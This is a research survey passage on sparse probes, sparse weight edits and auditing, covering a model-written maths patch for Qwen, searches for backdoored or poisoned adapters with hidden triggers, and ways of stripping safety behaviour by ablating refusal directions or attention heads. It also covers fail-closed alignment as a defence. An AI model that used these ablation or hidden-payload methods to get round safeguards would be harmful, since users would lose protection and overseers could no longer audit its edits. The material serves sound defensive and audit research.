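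"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports signs of superposition in early layers. Probes for 21 compound terms, such as "social security", identified many neurons that detected a term almost perfectly in the probing data. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security", but the other phrases they responded to were mostly different. Adding up the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed.

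In middle layers, some neurons seemed to specialise in a single context. One responded to French text, and another to the word "return", but only in Go code. Gurnee and colleagues removed such neurons by setting them to zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, removing one raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected other text. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing one raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore be a good indicator of French text but contribute little to the model's predictions on it.

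As models grew, programming languages and facts could be read from fewer neurons, but the number needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some features may also split into narrower ones as models grow. A large model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and online shouting, which would make "text in capitals" harder to read from one neuron.

The choice of examples also affects which neurons a probe picks out. If the examples contrast politicians with random words, the probe may pick out a neuron for people in general. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.95. But less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. A probe for dangerous requests could similarly pick out neurons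 that respond to any mention of weapons.

### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

If superposition mixes concepts together, researchers can try to separate them before probing. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each entry, or latent, will correspond to one concept, so that a probe needs only a few latents.

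Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Google's Gemma-2-9B. They compared probes on 16 or 128 autoencoder latents with five ordinary methods that used the model's activations directly. In most of the comparisons, they picked whichever method did best on a validation set and checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the test score.

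Adding autoencoder probes to the researcher's options did not improve results. With plenty of training data, the researcher would have picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong. They also did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. Overall, they beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of datasets.

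Earlier work had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes that used the whole text instead of just the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the autoencoder probes' win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods could also use the whole text.

The latents had some uses. One that responded to ungrammatical sentences helped reveal that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, although logistic regression revealed this too. This single latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than a 128-latent probe or logistic regression.

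### When a sparse probe fails

A sparse probe may score low only because it uses too few neurons or latents. If an edit turned model A into model B, the accuracy of a one-neuron probe would fall from 97.7% to 69.1%. That could suggest the model had lost much of its information about French, but a 16-neuron probe would do as well as before. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that autoencoder probes became more accurate when they used more latents.

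A probe can also fail because the text has changed. One latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, its score fell to 0.64. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, but that is weak evidence about whether the model understands it.

The type of probe matters too. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which two rarely active features share one dimension, with the first stored as a positive number and the second as a negative one. Keeping only the positive part recovers the first feature almost perfectly, and doing the same after flipping the sign recovers the second. But any purely linear formula leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues add that sparse probes cannot detect features that a model builds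 up over several layers.

For these reasons, a failed sparse probe is weak evidence that unlearning has worked, unless larger and more flexible probes also fail. A successful probe can also mislead, because sparse probing selects the smallest set of neurons that works and may miss redundant neurons like those described earlier.

### From reading to controlling

A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. Suppose two neurons both turn on for dangerous requests, but only the second affects the model's answer. A probe would detect dangerous requests equally well from either neuron, yet setting the first to zero would not change the answer. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring how behaviour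 changes.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used interventions to find which MLP neurons matter when Llama 3.1 8B chooses between a singular and a plural verb. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones and set all other MLP neurons to their average activations. They measured how much of the preference survived with a score called faithfulness:

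faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with no neurons) / (preference in the full model − preference with no neurons)

The circuit is the set of neurons they kept, and "no neurons" means that every MLP neuron is set to its average activation. They also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's neurons to their average activations and leaving the rest alone. A circuit that contains the whole mechanism should score 1 on the first test and leave almost none of the preference on the second.

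About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests (counting a neuron separately at each position in the text). These circuits are as sparse as those made of autoencoder latents. Earlier studies had reported far larger circuits partly because they examined an MLP's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This is good evidence of a concentrated mechanism, but only for a narrow grammatical choice in sentences built from templates.

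Arora and colleagues also studied a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced a circuit of 257 neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions. These neurons fell into six groups, and the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the model's top answer, although its descriptions were equally readable. Across 50 such questions, however, adjusting a single neuron was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

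### Activating a task with 64 neurons

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of neurons that could make a model perform a task it had not been told to do. The 12 tasks included translating a word into French, naming a country's capital and picking out the one fruit in a list. In this study, a "neuron" is one number in the output of an attention head, not an MLP neuron.

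The method measures how each neuron's average activation differs between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none. It uses gradients to estimate which of these differences would most help the model give the right answer, and adds those to the activations. It then repeatedly adjusts which neurons it changes and how strongly it changes each one.

These adjustments matter because neurons interact. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model that copies its input x twice and multiplies the copies, giving x². When x is 1, adding 1 to the input raises the output from 1 to 4, a change of +3. Subtracting 2 from one of the copies instead lowers the output to −1, a change of −2. Making both changes turns the copies into 0 and 2, so the output falls to 0, a change of −1 rather than the +1 obtained by adding the separate effects. Methods that score each component separately,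 as Steer2Edit does, can miss these interactions.

The table gives average accuracy in percent, first on six tasks where the answer does not appear in the prompt and then on six where it does:

| Intervention | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 28 | 4 / 3 | 1 / 12 |
| Dense function vector, best layer | 57 / 63 | 33 / 43 | not tested |
| 64 neurons, no repeated adjustment | 66 / 73 | 53 / 65 | 72 / 74 |
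| 64 neurons, full method | 89 / 98 | 87 / 98 | 86 / 96 |
| 2,560 to 4,096 neurons, full method | 90 / 99 | 89 / 99 | 89 / 99 |

With 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of those available, the full method easily beat function vectors, a dense steering method that adds the averaged outputs of selected attention heads. On some tasks, between 4 and 32 neurons were enough. But sparsity may not explain the advantage, because the sparse method optimised its changes to produce correct answers and function vectors are not optimised this way. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the number of neurons. The larger sets did one to three percentage points better, so limiting the intervention to 64 neurons reduced accuracy slightly.

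The models could already do these tasks when given examples, so the interventions only had to switch on an existing ability. That may be easier than changing when a model refuses.

### A weak dial for refusal

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, tried to control refusal in Qwen3-1.7B by intervening on at most eight of its 448 attention heads. Zhang measured refusal as the model's preference for starting its reply with words such as "Sorry" over words such as "Sure", and tried to make this preference on a harmless request match its value on a harmful one. Zhang tested every combination of three ways of choosing the heads, two ways of setting the direction of the change and eight random splits of the data, for a total of 48 interventions.

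In all 48 cases, a stronger intervention always moved the preference further towards refusal, but none reached the target of closing at least 60% of the gap. On average, 77% to 93% of the gap remained. In all 48 cases, applying the opposite change to harmful requests also failed to make the model treat them like harmless ones.

Zhang then let a feedback program adjust the strength to reach five chosen levels of the preference. Depending on the method, it reached between 12 and 22 of 40 targets, of which 10 needed no intervention. Most of the misses were small, but the five levels were close together, so reaching them required much less than full control.

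One of the three methods barely changed the model's predictions on unrelated questions but left about 93% of the refusal gap. The other two left 77% to 80% of the gap and changed those predictions seven to eight times as much.

These results don't rule out controlling refusal through a few heads. The Steer2Edit weight edit described earlier greatly increased refusal in Llama-2, mainly by changing a few attention heads. Zhang's measure also covered only the model's first word. In a test with 16 tokens of output, the model was still reasoning when the text ended, so there was no final answer to judge.

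### More than one set of controls

Earlier experiments on truthfulness suggested that even when a small set of neurons controls a behaviour, other sets may work too. Ernst and colleagues found that very small sets worked best when spread over several layers, but with 64 or more neurons they also got good results within a single layer, so the same task had at least two effective sets of controls.

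Zhang found something similar for multiple-choice questions in Qwen3-4B. Zhang chose up to eight places to intervene, out of 108 across the model's layers, and then tested them on new questions. When Zhang recalculated the strength and direction of each change for the new questions, interventions at the chosen places produced 94% to 108% of the desired change in the model's preferences (above 100% is an overshoot). Interventions at random places produced about 75% on average, though this varied widely between runs. When Zhang reused the strengths and directions from the original questions, both chosen and random places produced only 2% to 4%. Most of the control therefore came from information about the new questions, so success at the chosen places is weak evidence that they have a special role.

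The same neurons can also appear in interventions for many different concepts. Ernst and colleagues made 256-neuron interventions that steered Gemma-2-9B's writing towards particular concepts. Across 150 concepts, 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the interventions, so these shared neurons made up at least a quarter of the average set. The remaining neurons were more specific, and related concepts tended to have more of them in common. Weakening a whole set to suppress one dangerous topic might therefore affect the model's writing on many harmless ones.

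## Whether a sparse edit can be read and checked

Someone who receives a safety edit from another team or AI model needs to know which parameters changed, what the change does, and what else it could do in untested situations. Sparsity directly helps only with the first, because it shortens the list of changed parameters. That help is limited, because anyone with both versions of the model can subtract one from the other and get the full list for a dense edit too. Understanding the edit depends on knowing what the changed parameters do in the model.

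### A patch written by another model

The best-studied example is the mathematics patch from earlier sections. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, write the patch for Qwen3.5-0.8B. It changed 0.016% of the weights and raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) uses the released logs to explain how the patch works. Before the patch, 93% of the model's answers hit the 32,768-token limit without reaching a conclusion, mostly because of looping. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing productive reasoning with a looping version of it. The difference between the model's average activations on the productive and looping texts, scaled to length 1, is u, a direction in which the activations move when the model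 loops.

Each MLP ends with a matrix whose column wⱼ holds what neuron j adds to the model's activations. The patch changes a column to

wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u

where u · wⱼ measures how strongly the column pushes towards looping. Setting α to 1 removes the push, and setting it to 6 reverses the push and makes it five times as strong. In two dimensions, if u is (1, 0) and the column is (0.3, 0.4), an α of 6 turns the column into (−1.5, 0.4).

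The final patch used a strength (α) of 6 on 64 columns in each of layers 15 and 19. Each column has 1,024 entries, for a total of 131,072. In *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) counted 130,188 entries whose stored value changed. One direction, one strength and a list of 128 columns fully describe the patch, so it is about as readable as an edit to a language model can be.

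### Why the patch is readable

The patch is readable mainly because of its structure. Every edited column changes by a multiple of u, so the change to each matrix has rank one:

ΔW = u vᵀ

Here v has one entry per column, which is zero for every column the patch doesn't change. When the MLP's neurons have activations h, the patch adds (v · h)u to the output.

An edit to all 3,584 columns in both layers changes 56 times as many weights but is even easier to describe, because it needs no list of columns. Astra tried several such edits, testing each on a new batch of practice problems:

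| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, random direction | 12.5% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Sparsity did not make the edit more readable. The sparse version scored highest, but it also used a larger α, and some of the difference could come from the change of problems.

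A reviewer with only the changed weights could recover u by factoring the weight difference, but would then have 1,024 unlabelled numbers. To learn that u represents looping, the reviewer would have to run the model on looping and productive text, as Astra did.

The exact columns also matter less than they might seem to. Barry chose v with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. It looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that met two kinds of requirement:

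v · h ≤ −δ on looping tokens

|v · h| ≤ ε on productive tokens

The patch must therefore push the model away from looping by at least δ when it is looping, and by no more than ε in either direction when it isn't. No v met every requirement, so the program penalised violations. Barry then kept only the eight most useful columns in each layer. The scores below are percentages, and IFEval is a test of following instructions:

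| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's patch | 130,188 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, direction from the model's own text | 16,271 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

An edit one-eighth the size did about as well. The linear program also gives a reviewer a written statement of what the edit should do, which a list of weights cannot provide. That statement covers only the tokens Barry labelled, though.

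*A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It showed that the patch is equivalent to steering activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. Researchers can read the patch because they already understand steering.

### Replications and criticisms

The improvement is easy to reproduce. When Mendoza-Smith reran the original patch, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.7% to 51.5%. Critics mainly dispute what the improvement means.

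Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the unpatched model scored between 44% and 52% with its thinking mode off. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and raised its score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. These results agree with Yang and colleagues' earlier finding that the patch let the model finish calculations it could already do. A reviewer who saw only the MATH-500 score could easily have concluded that the patch taught the model mathematics.

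Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the original work combined very different techniques. Astra worked from raw weights alone in only three experiments, on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For the Qwen patch, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. In another experiment, which resembled an audit, Astra had to pick out a version of Gemma 3 that had become sycophantic (too eager to please the user). It failed when it could analyse the weights with Python but not run the model. When it could also see the model's attention patterns on up to 16 texts, it was right all three times.

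Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that some of the original results rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers. Maier also praises Takehi and colleagues for releasing complete logs, which can help an auditor more than the weights do. According to Barry, the logs show that Astra found the direction u in 15 minutes and then spent about eight hours choosing columns and strengths by trial and error. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an editor can improve a benchmark score by searching well, without understanding the network. The resulting edit may still work, but a reviewer should treat the editor's explanation as a hypothesis.

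In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute tested how much a model can learn from raw weights. They showed Astra the weights of four small game-playing networks, three times each. Astra named the game correctly all 12 times, but did no better than chance when they shuffled the weights. However, in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) pointed out that a few lines of Python can turn the first layer into a heatmap from which a person could recognise most of the games.

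Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three new games. Astra identified where things were on the board but missed most of the rules. In one game, a ship fires at the player, and Astra did not identify where the shots came from. An auditor would need to find hidden rules like this one.

Models also still lack the precision to repair or compress language models without serious collateral damage, according to *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight-space programming.

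### When the readable part does the work

The Qwen patch is a single case. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) examined many written edits and checked whether the readable parts were the ones that mattered.

Four leading AI models were each given 16 examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its opposite, and access to edit the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Each could run the small model up to 50 times but could not use gradients. The edited model was then tested on the task with no examples in its prompt.

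The most distinctive edits turned a nearly silent MLP neuron into a switch. In this model, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input x, after passing one of them through a function called silu, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The editor sets both lists of input weights to αk, so that the neuron adds

silu(α(k · x)) × α(k · x) × d / (α silu(α))

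to the model's activations. The list k detects the format of the prompt, and d is the shift in activations that the 16 examples would have caused. If k · x is 1, everything except d cancels and the neuron adds exactly d. If k · x is only 0.1 and α is large, it adds about 1% of d. The neuron therefore stays quiet on most other text.

Skianis and Likas read the weights of 87 completed edits and found this switch in 32 of them. Another 17 rewrote one whole output matrix (about 4.4 million entries) and relied on neurons that already responded to the prompt. These edits were also readable, though far from sparse. The remaining 38 changed word embeddings or other matrices and fitted neither description.

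Skianis and Likas then applied only the readable part of 47 of the 49 readable edits, and it kept at least 90% of the accuracy in 37 of them. In 28 of those 37, the readable part was the whole edit, so nothing else could have produced the result. Among the other 19 edits, the readable part was enough in only nine. Five needed both parts, and in the last five the neuron was present but other changes were responsible for the accuracy. A reviewer who stopped after finding the neuron in one of those last five would have explained the wrong part of the edit.

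Reading the switches did help predict where the edits would fail. In 23 edits where the switches worked, the largest switch had a median activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and 0 on ordinary text. It responded much more to the prompt format, which all six tasks shared, than to the task itself. An edit like this should fail when the wording changes and might disturb other tasks that use the same format, and both happened. For one editor, accuracy fell to 13% when the prompts used a question-and-answer format. Another editor's edits lowered accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 13 percentage points, and two of those edits changed only 4,478 parameters each.

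Written edits were no more accurate than trained ones. The sparsest editor changed a median of 8,512 parameters and reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for a trained rank-one edit that changed 4.4 million. Skianis and Likas conclude that weight-space programming "adds legibility, not accuracy". But their tasks were mostly one-word transformations, which are much simpler than deciding which requests to refuse.

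### Networks that are sparse throughout

Stronger evidence that sparsity helps people understand a model comes from networks in which almost all the weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on Python code. After every training step, they applied the hard thresholding described earlier to the weights themselves, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

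Researchers tested sparse and ordinary dense networks on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still make it accurately. When the networks had equal overall ability, the circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense networks.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the network uses it to choose the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections in total to the rest of the network, so a person could check them all.

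Understanding another circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake, as an auditor would hope to do. This circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and lead the network to choose the wrong closing bracket, which it did.

In these experiments, the whole network is sparse. A sparse edit to an ordinary language model changes few weights, but its effects pass through billions of others that nobody has explained. For example, the columns in the Qwen patch affect activations that every later layer can use. Gao and colleagues also say that weight-sparse networks are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models, so developers can't simply switch to them.

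Even in these networks, many weights are hard to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set weights to zero one at a time and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a word for speaking".

To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. For example, if removing a weight everywhere raises the prediction loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the rule has recovered 80% of the increase. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover very little. A rule passed if the first test recovered at least 75%, the second recovered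 no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

The results depended greatly on whether the rules also had to work reliably on new text:

| Network | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

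These figures cover only nonzero weights. Sparse networks are clearly easier to explain, but only about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in them had rules that held on new text. Even those rules describe when a weight matters and don't explain what it computes. The drop between the columns also matters for auditors, because an explanation can look convincing on the examples that suggested it and fail on others.

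The clearest success involved a network for the game Breakout that an AI model, Astra, had built as if writing a program. The network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Goworek and colleagues asked two AI models to translate the network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The translations also showed that the network ignores the bricks, which the player is supposed to break.

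This worked because the network follows a few rules about where the ball will land. Recognising handwritten digits has no such simple rules, and when Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for that task, it averaged 50% accuracy. A basic method that compares each image with an average digit reached 82%. Deciding which requests are harmful is probably more like recognising digits than following a ball.

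### What 130,188 positions can hold

A short list of positions also says little about how much an edit could do. The Qwen patch changed 130,188 values, each stored in 16 bits. If an editor could put any value at each position, the patch could hold

130,188 × 16 = 2,083,008 bits

or about 260 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short novel in plain text. The positions themselves take up almost no space. They lie in 128 columns, and 12 bits are enough to pick one column out of 3,584, so the list of columns fits in 192 bytes. A reviewer who checks only which weights changed has looked at less than a thousandth of the information in the patch.

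Most possible values for those 260 kilobytes would break the model, but a useful change can be very small. The 13 trained numbers that brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K would fit in 26 bytes at the same precision.

Checking the structure of an edit narrows down what it could contain much more than counting the positions it changes. If every edited column changes by a multiple of one direction, as in the Qwen patch, the edit needs only 1,024 numbers for the direction and 128 for the columns, or about 2.3 kilobytes. A reviewer can test for this by factoring the weight difference. But 2.3 kilobytes is still nearly 90 times the size of the 13-number edit, so even an edit with this structure could have effects that nobody asked for.

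Mendoza-Smith found that a useful sparse patch can carry a second, unrequested behaviour. He cites a 2022 result by Goldwasser and colleagues that hidden behaviours can in principle be computationally infeasible to detect. Confirming that an edit is small and improves the requested score therefore doesn't show that it is safe.

### Behaviour the weights do not settle

A reviewer who correctly reads every number an edit changed may still not know how the model will behave in use. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 1,461 problems about small networks. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and run each network up to 50 times.

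Astra solved all 448 problems whose answers follow from the weights alone, such as finding the largest output a network can produce over a given range of inputs. It solved 514 of the 742 problems whose answers depended on how the network behaved on real data that Astra hadn't seen, such as new photographs.

In two kinds of task that were especially close to auditing, Astra had to identify a property of a network or judge whether a claim about a network was true. Across both, it solved all 55 problems that could be settled from the weights alone, but only 97 of the 183 that depended on unseen data. One of its recurring mistakes was to assume that networks with similar weights behave alike. A reviewer who trusts an edit because it leaves 99.98% of the weights unchanged makes the same assumption.

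These limits may not last. The newer Astra 6.2 did much better on 30 of the hardest problems than the version in the main test. But a safety edit's effects depend on what people will ask the model, and the weights do not contain that information. A reviewer therefore needs realistic and varied prompts as well as the list of changes.

### Reading dense differences

A reviewer who has the original model can also use tools that don't need the edit to be sparse. Several of them start by splitting the weight difference into a sum of rank-one changes:

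ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has a direction u that it adds to the output, a pattern v that determines which inputs trigger it, and a size s. The terms run from largest to smallest, so a reviewer can begin with the ones that matter most. Watch the Weights, a method from 2025, monitors how strongly the model's activations line up with the leading directions. If the activations line up unusually well on some prompt, the prompt may be triggering behaviour the model learned during fine-tuning.

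This approach works better for low-rank edits than for sparse ones. The Qwen patch has one main term in each edited layer. A rank-16 LoRA adapter has at most 16 terms in each matrix it changes, however many weights it touches. But the diagonal edit described earlier, which changes only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, has 4,096 terms, and if all the changes are the same size, none stands out. The sparse updates from reinforcement learning also had nearly the highest possible rank, so they would be hard to read this way even though they left most weights unchanged.

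Other tools examine what the edited model does. One approach takes the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the first few tokens of random text. If the fine-tuning covered a narrow subject, adding this difference to the model's activations can make it write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. In tests on models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, an AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

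Diff Interpretation Tuning, another method from 2025, uses an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. Researchers train the adapter on many artificial edits whose effects they already know. The descriptions can be wrong, so they still need checking against the model's behaviour.

Sparsity does have one practical advantage when the original model is available. A reviewer can restore the edited parts to their old values one at a time and see what changes. The Qwen patch has 128 edited columns, so this takes 128 trials, plus another 8,128 to test every pair. An edit to all the columns in both layers would require 7,168 single trials and more than 25 million paired ones. Redundancy could still hide an effect that appears only when several columns act together, and the reviewer sees only effects that the test prompts bring out.

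Having the original model, or even the difference itself, doesn't guarantee a successful audit. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two small language models as plain text, one of them poisoned to write gibberish in response to a certain keyword. Without being able to run code, Astra picked the right model in all 10 attempts when the poisoning took place throughout training. When the poisoning came from a little extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. The second case is closer to a safety edit, because the two models differ only by small changes spread over all the weights.

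They also gave Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B with pairs of LoRA adapters, which contain the whole weight difference in compact form. In 23 of 32 attempts, Astra picked out an adapter that made the model lie or run a scam. It picked out adapters with a hidden trigger in 13 of 32 attempts at one level of reasoning effort and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing. Astra didn't identify the trigger or the behaviour it set off in any of those 64 attempts. The study had no sparse edits with the same hidden behaviours, so we can't tell from it whether a shorter list of changes would have made those behaviours easier to find.

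## What happens when part of the safety mechanism is disabled

A concentrated refusal mechanism gives a clear target to an attacker who has the model's weights. Many models have this weakness, including models made safe without a sparse edit.

### How concentrated refusal is

Safety neurons are neurons whose removal weakens refusal much more than it weakens general ability. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which disabling between 0.2% and 3% of neurons almost entirely removed refusal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, found that safety neurons made up less than 1% of all parameters and were mostly in the attention layers. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that about 5% of neurons are needed to restore 90% of a model's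 safety performance. These percentages are all small, but they aren't directly comparable because the studies define and select neurons differently.

Attention heads show the same pattern. In an example from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B refused a harmful request but answered it with 50 of its 1,024 heads disabled.

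Refusal can also depend on a single direction in the activations. When Coalson and Hong removed one such direction, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 2.5% to 92% in Llama3-8B and from 1.5% to 60% in Gemma2-9B. All six types of jailbreak prompt they tested weakened the model's activation along this direction, by up to 83%. A concentrated mechanism may therefore help attackers who can only write prompts, as well as those who have the weights.

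Not every model is like this. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three candidate directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Removing one turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing another turned none. Removing the third stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the model write nonsense. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model can't do. Most had clearly different directions, and removing one component of refusal left several others in place.

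### When extra pathways help

A model can have several refusal directions and still lose its safeguard when one fails. It depends on how the directions work together.

Suppose that a model has three pathways for refusal and that an attack disables each with a probability of 0.2. If any one pathway can produce a refusal by itself, the attack has to disable all three. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is

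0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

compared with 0.2 for a single pathway. But if refusal needs all three pathways to work, the attack has to disable only one of them, and the chance of failure rises to

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488

The extra pathways are backups in the first case and extra weak points in the second.

Backups also help much less if they tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about combining AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten methods each fail with a probability of 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if the methods always fail under the same conditions.

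Pathways inside one model share the same input and much of the same training, so their failures are probably somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that one attack in ten disables all three pathways at once. In the remaining attacks, each pathway fails independently with a probability of 1/9, which keeps its overall failure rate at 0.2. The chance of losing all three is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

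This is about half the risk with one pathway, but more than 12 times the risk with three independent pathways. Adding more pathways of this kind could never bring the risk below 0.1.

### Training a model to refuse without its usual directions

Coalson and Hong call a model "fail-open" if losing one part of its refusal mechanism makes it comply with harmful requests. Their method, fail-closed alignment, is meant to create pathways that can each cause refusal when others fail.

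Training runs for ten rounds. Each round identifies a direction that the current model relies on for refusal, then blocks it along with all the directions from earlier rounds. The model must learn to refuse harmful requests anyway, while behaving as before on harmless ones. The training minimises

(error on refusals with known directions blocked) + λ × (drift on harmless requests)

Drift is the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and trained models, and λ sets its weight. The blocks apply only during training, so the finished model can use both its old and new pathways.

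Coalson and Hong tested the method on five models with six types of jailbreak. They also gave each model 50 harmless requests that look dangerous and 1,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows percentages before and after training:

| Model | Average jailbreak success | Answered harmless requests that look dangerous | Answered ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2 → 1.0 | 72 → 46 | 99.3 → 97.4 |
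| Llama3-8B | 10.9 → 0.5 | 98 → 92 | 98.9 → 98.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9 → 1.1 | 98 → 88 | 97.5 → 97.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5 → 4.6 | 100 → 76 | 97.4 → 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 → 1.1 | 94 → 96 | 98.7 → 98.4 |

Jailbreak success fell by between 90.3% and 97.3%, to an average of 1.6%. The trained models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, but this figure averages the last two columns, which obscures most of the drop in compliance. On harmless requests that look dangerous, compliance fell from 92.4% to 79.6%.

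Latent adversarial training came closest to fail-closed alignment. It disturbs a model's activations during training so that the model learns to refuse harmful requests despite the disturbance. The average jailbreak success rate was 2.1% with this method and 1.6% with fail-closed alignment, a difference that could be due to chance. But models given latent adversarial training answered only 77.6% of harmless requests, so fail-closed alignment gave a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and staying useful.

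### Are the new pathways really backups?

Low jailbreak success could mean that a model has backup pathways or that training strengthened a single one. To test this in Llama3-8B, Coalson and Hong removed all ten of the directions found during training. The model then answered only 1% of harmful requests.

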